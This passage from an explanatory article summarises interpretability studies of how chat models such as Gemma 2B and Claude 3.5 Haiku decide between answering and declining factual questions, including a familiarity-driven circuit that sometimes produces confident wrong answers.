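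Chat models sometimes answer a question even when their internal activations contain some information that the answer is likely to be wrong. Ferrando and colleagues studied the questions that an older chat model, Gemma 2B, had not declined, and looked for features that separated its right answers from its wrong ones. One feature, measured before the model began to answer, separated them with an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, this feature was active on phrases about unknown or undisclosed facts.

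### Declining by default

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers approximated parts of the model with a network of more interpretable features, mapped how these features affected a reply, and tested the result by changing the features in the model itself.

When researchers asked the model which sport Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name, plays, it replied that it could not find a record of him. A group of "can't answer" features produced this reply. These features seem to be on by default, because they were activated by features that respond to any conversation between a user and an assistant. Anthropic, which develops Claude, also describes declining as the model's default behaviour. When the question was about Michael Jordan, features for familiar names and known answers suppressed the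 "can't answer" features, and the model replied "Basketball". When the researchers strengthened the known-answer features in the question about Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport. Without the chat format, it completed a sentence about Batkin with "Pickleball", as a base model might.

This mechanism can fail when the model recognises a name but cannot answer the question correctly. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model gave a famous one that he did not write. Some known-answer features were active, though less so than for Michael Jordan, and they suppressed the "can't answer" features. When the researchers weakened the known-answer features enough, the model declined to answer.

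Here the model relied on an internal signal but was still overconfident, because the signal tracked familiarity more than knowledge. The model that Cheang and colleagues trained to refuse had a similar weakness.

The circuit is probably incomplete. Lindsey and colleagues needed strong interventions to change the replies, and activating the unknown-name features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Michael Jordan. Their method gave satisfying explanations for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their examples from those. The circuit also responds to a name, whereas calibrated abstention would require the model to estimate how likely its particular answer is to be right.
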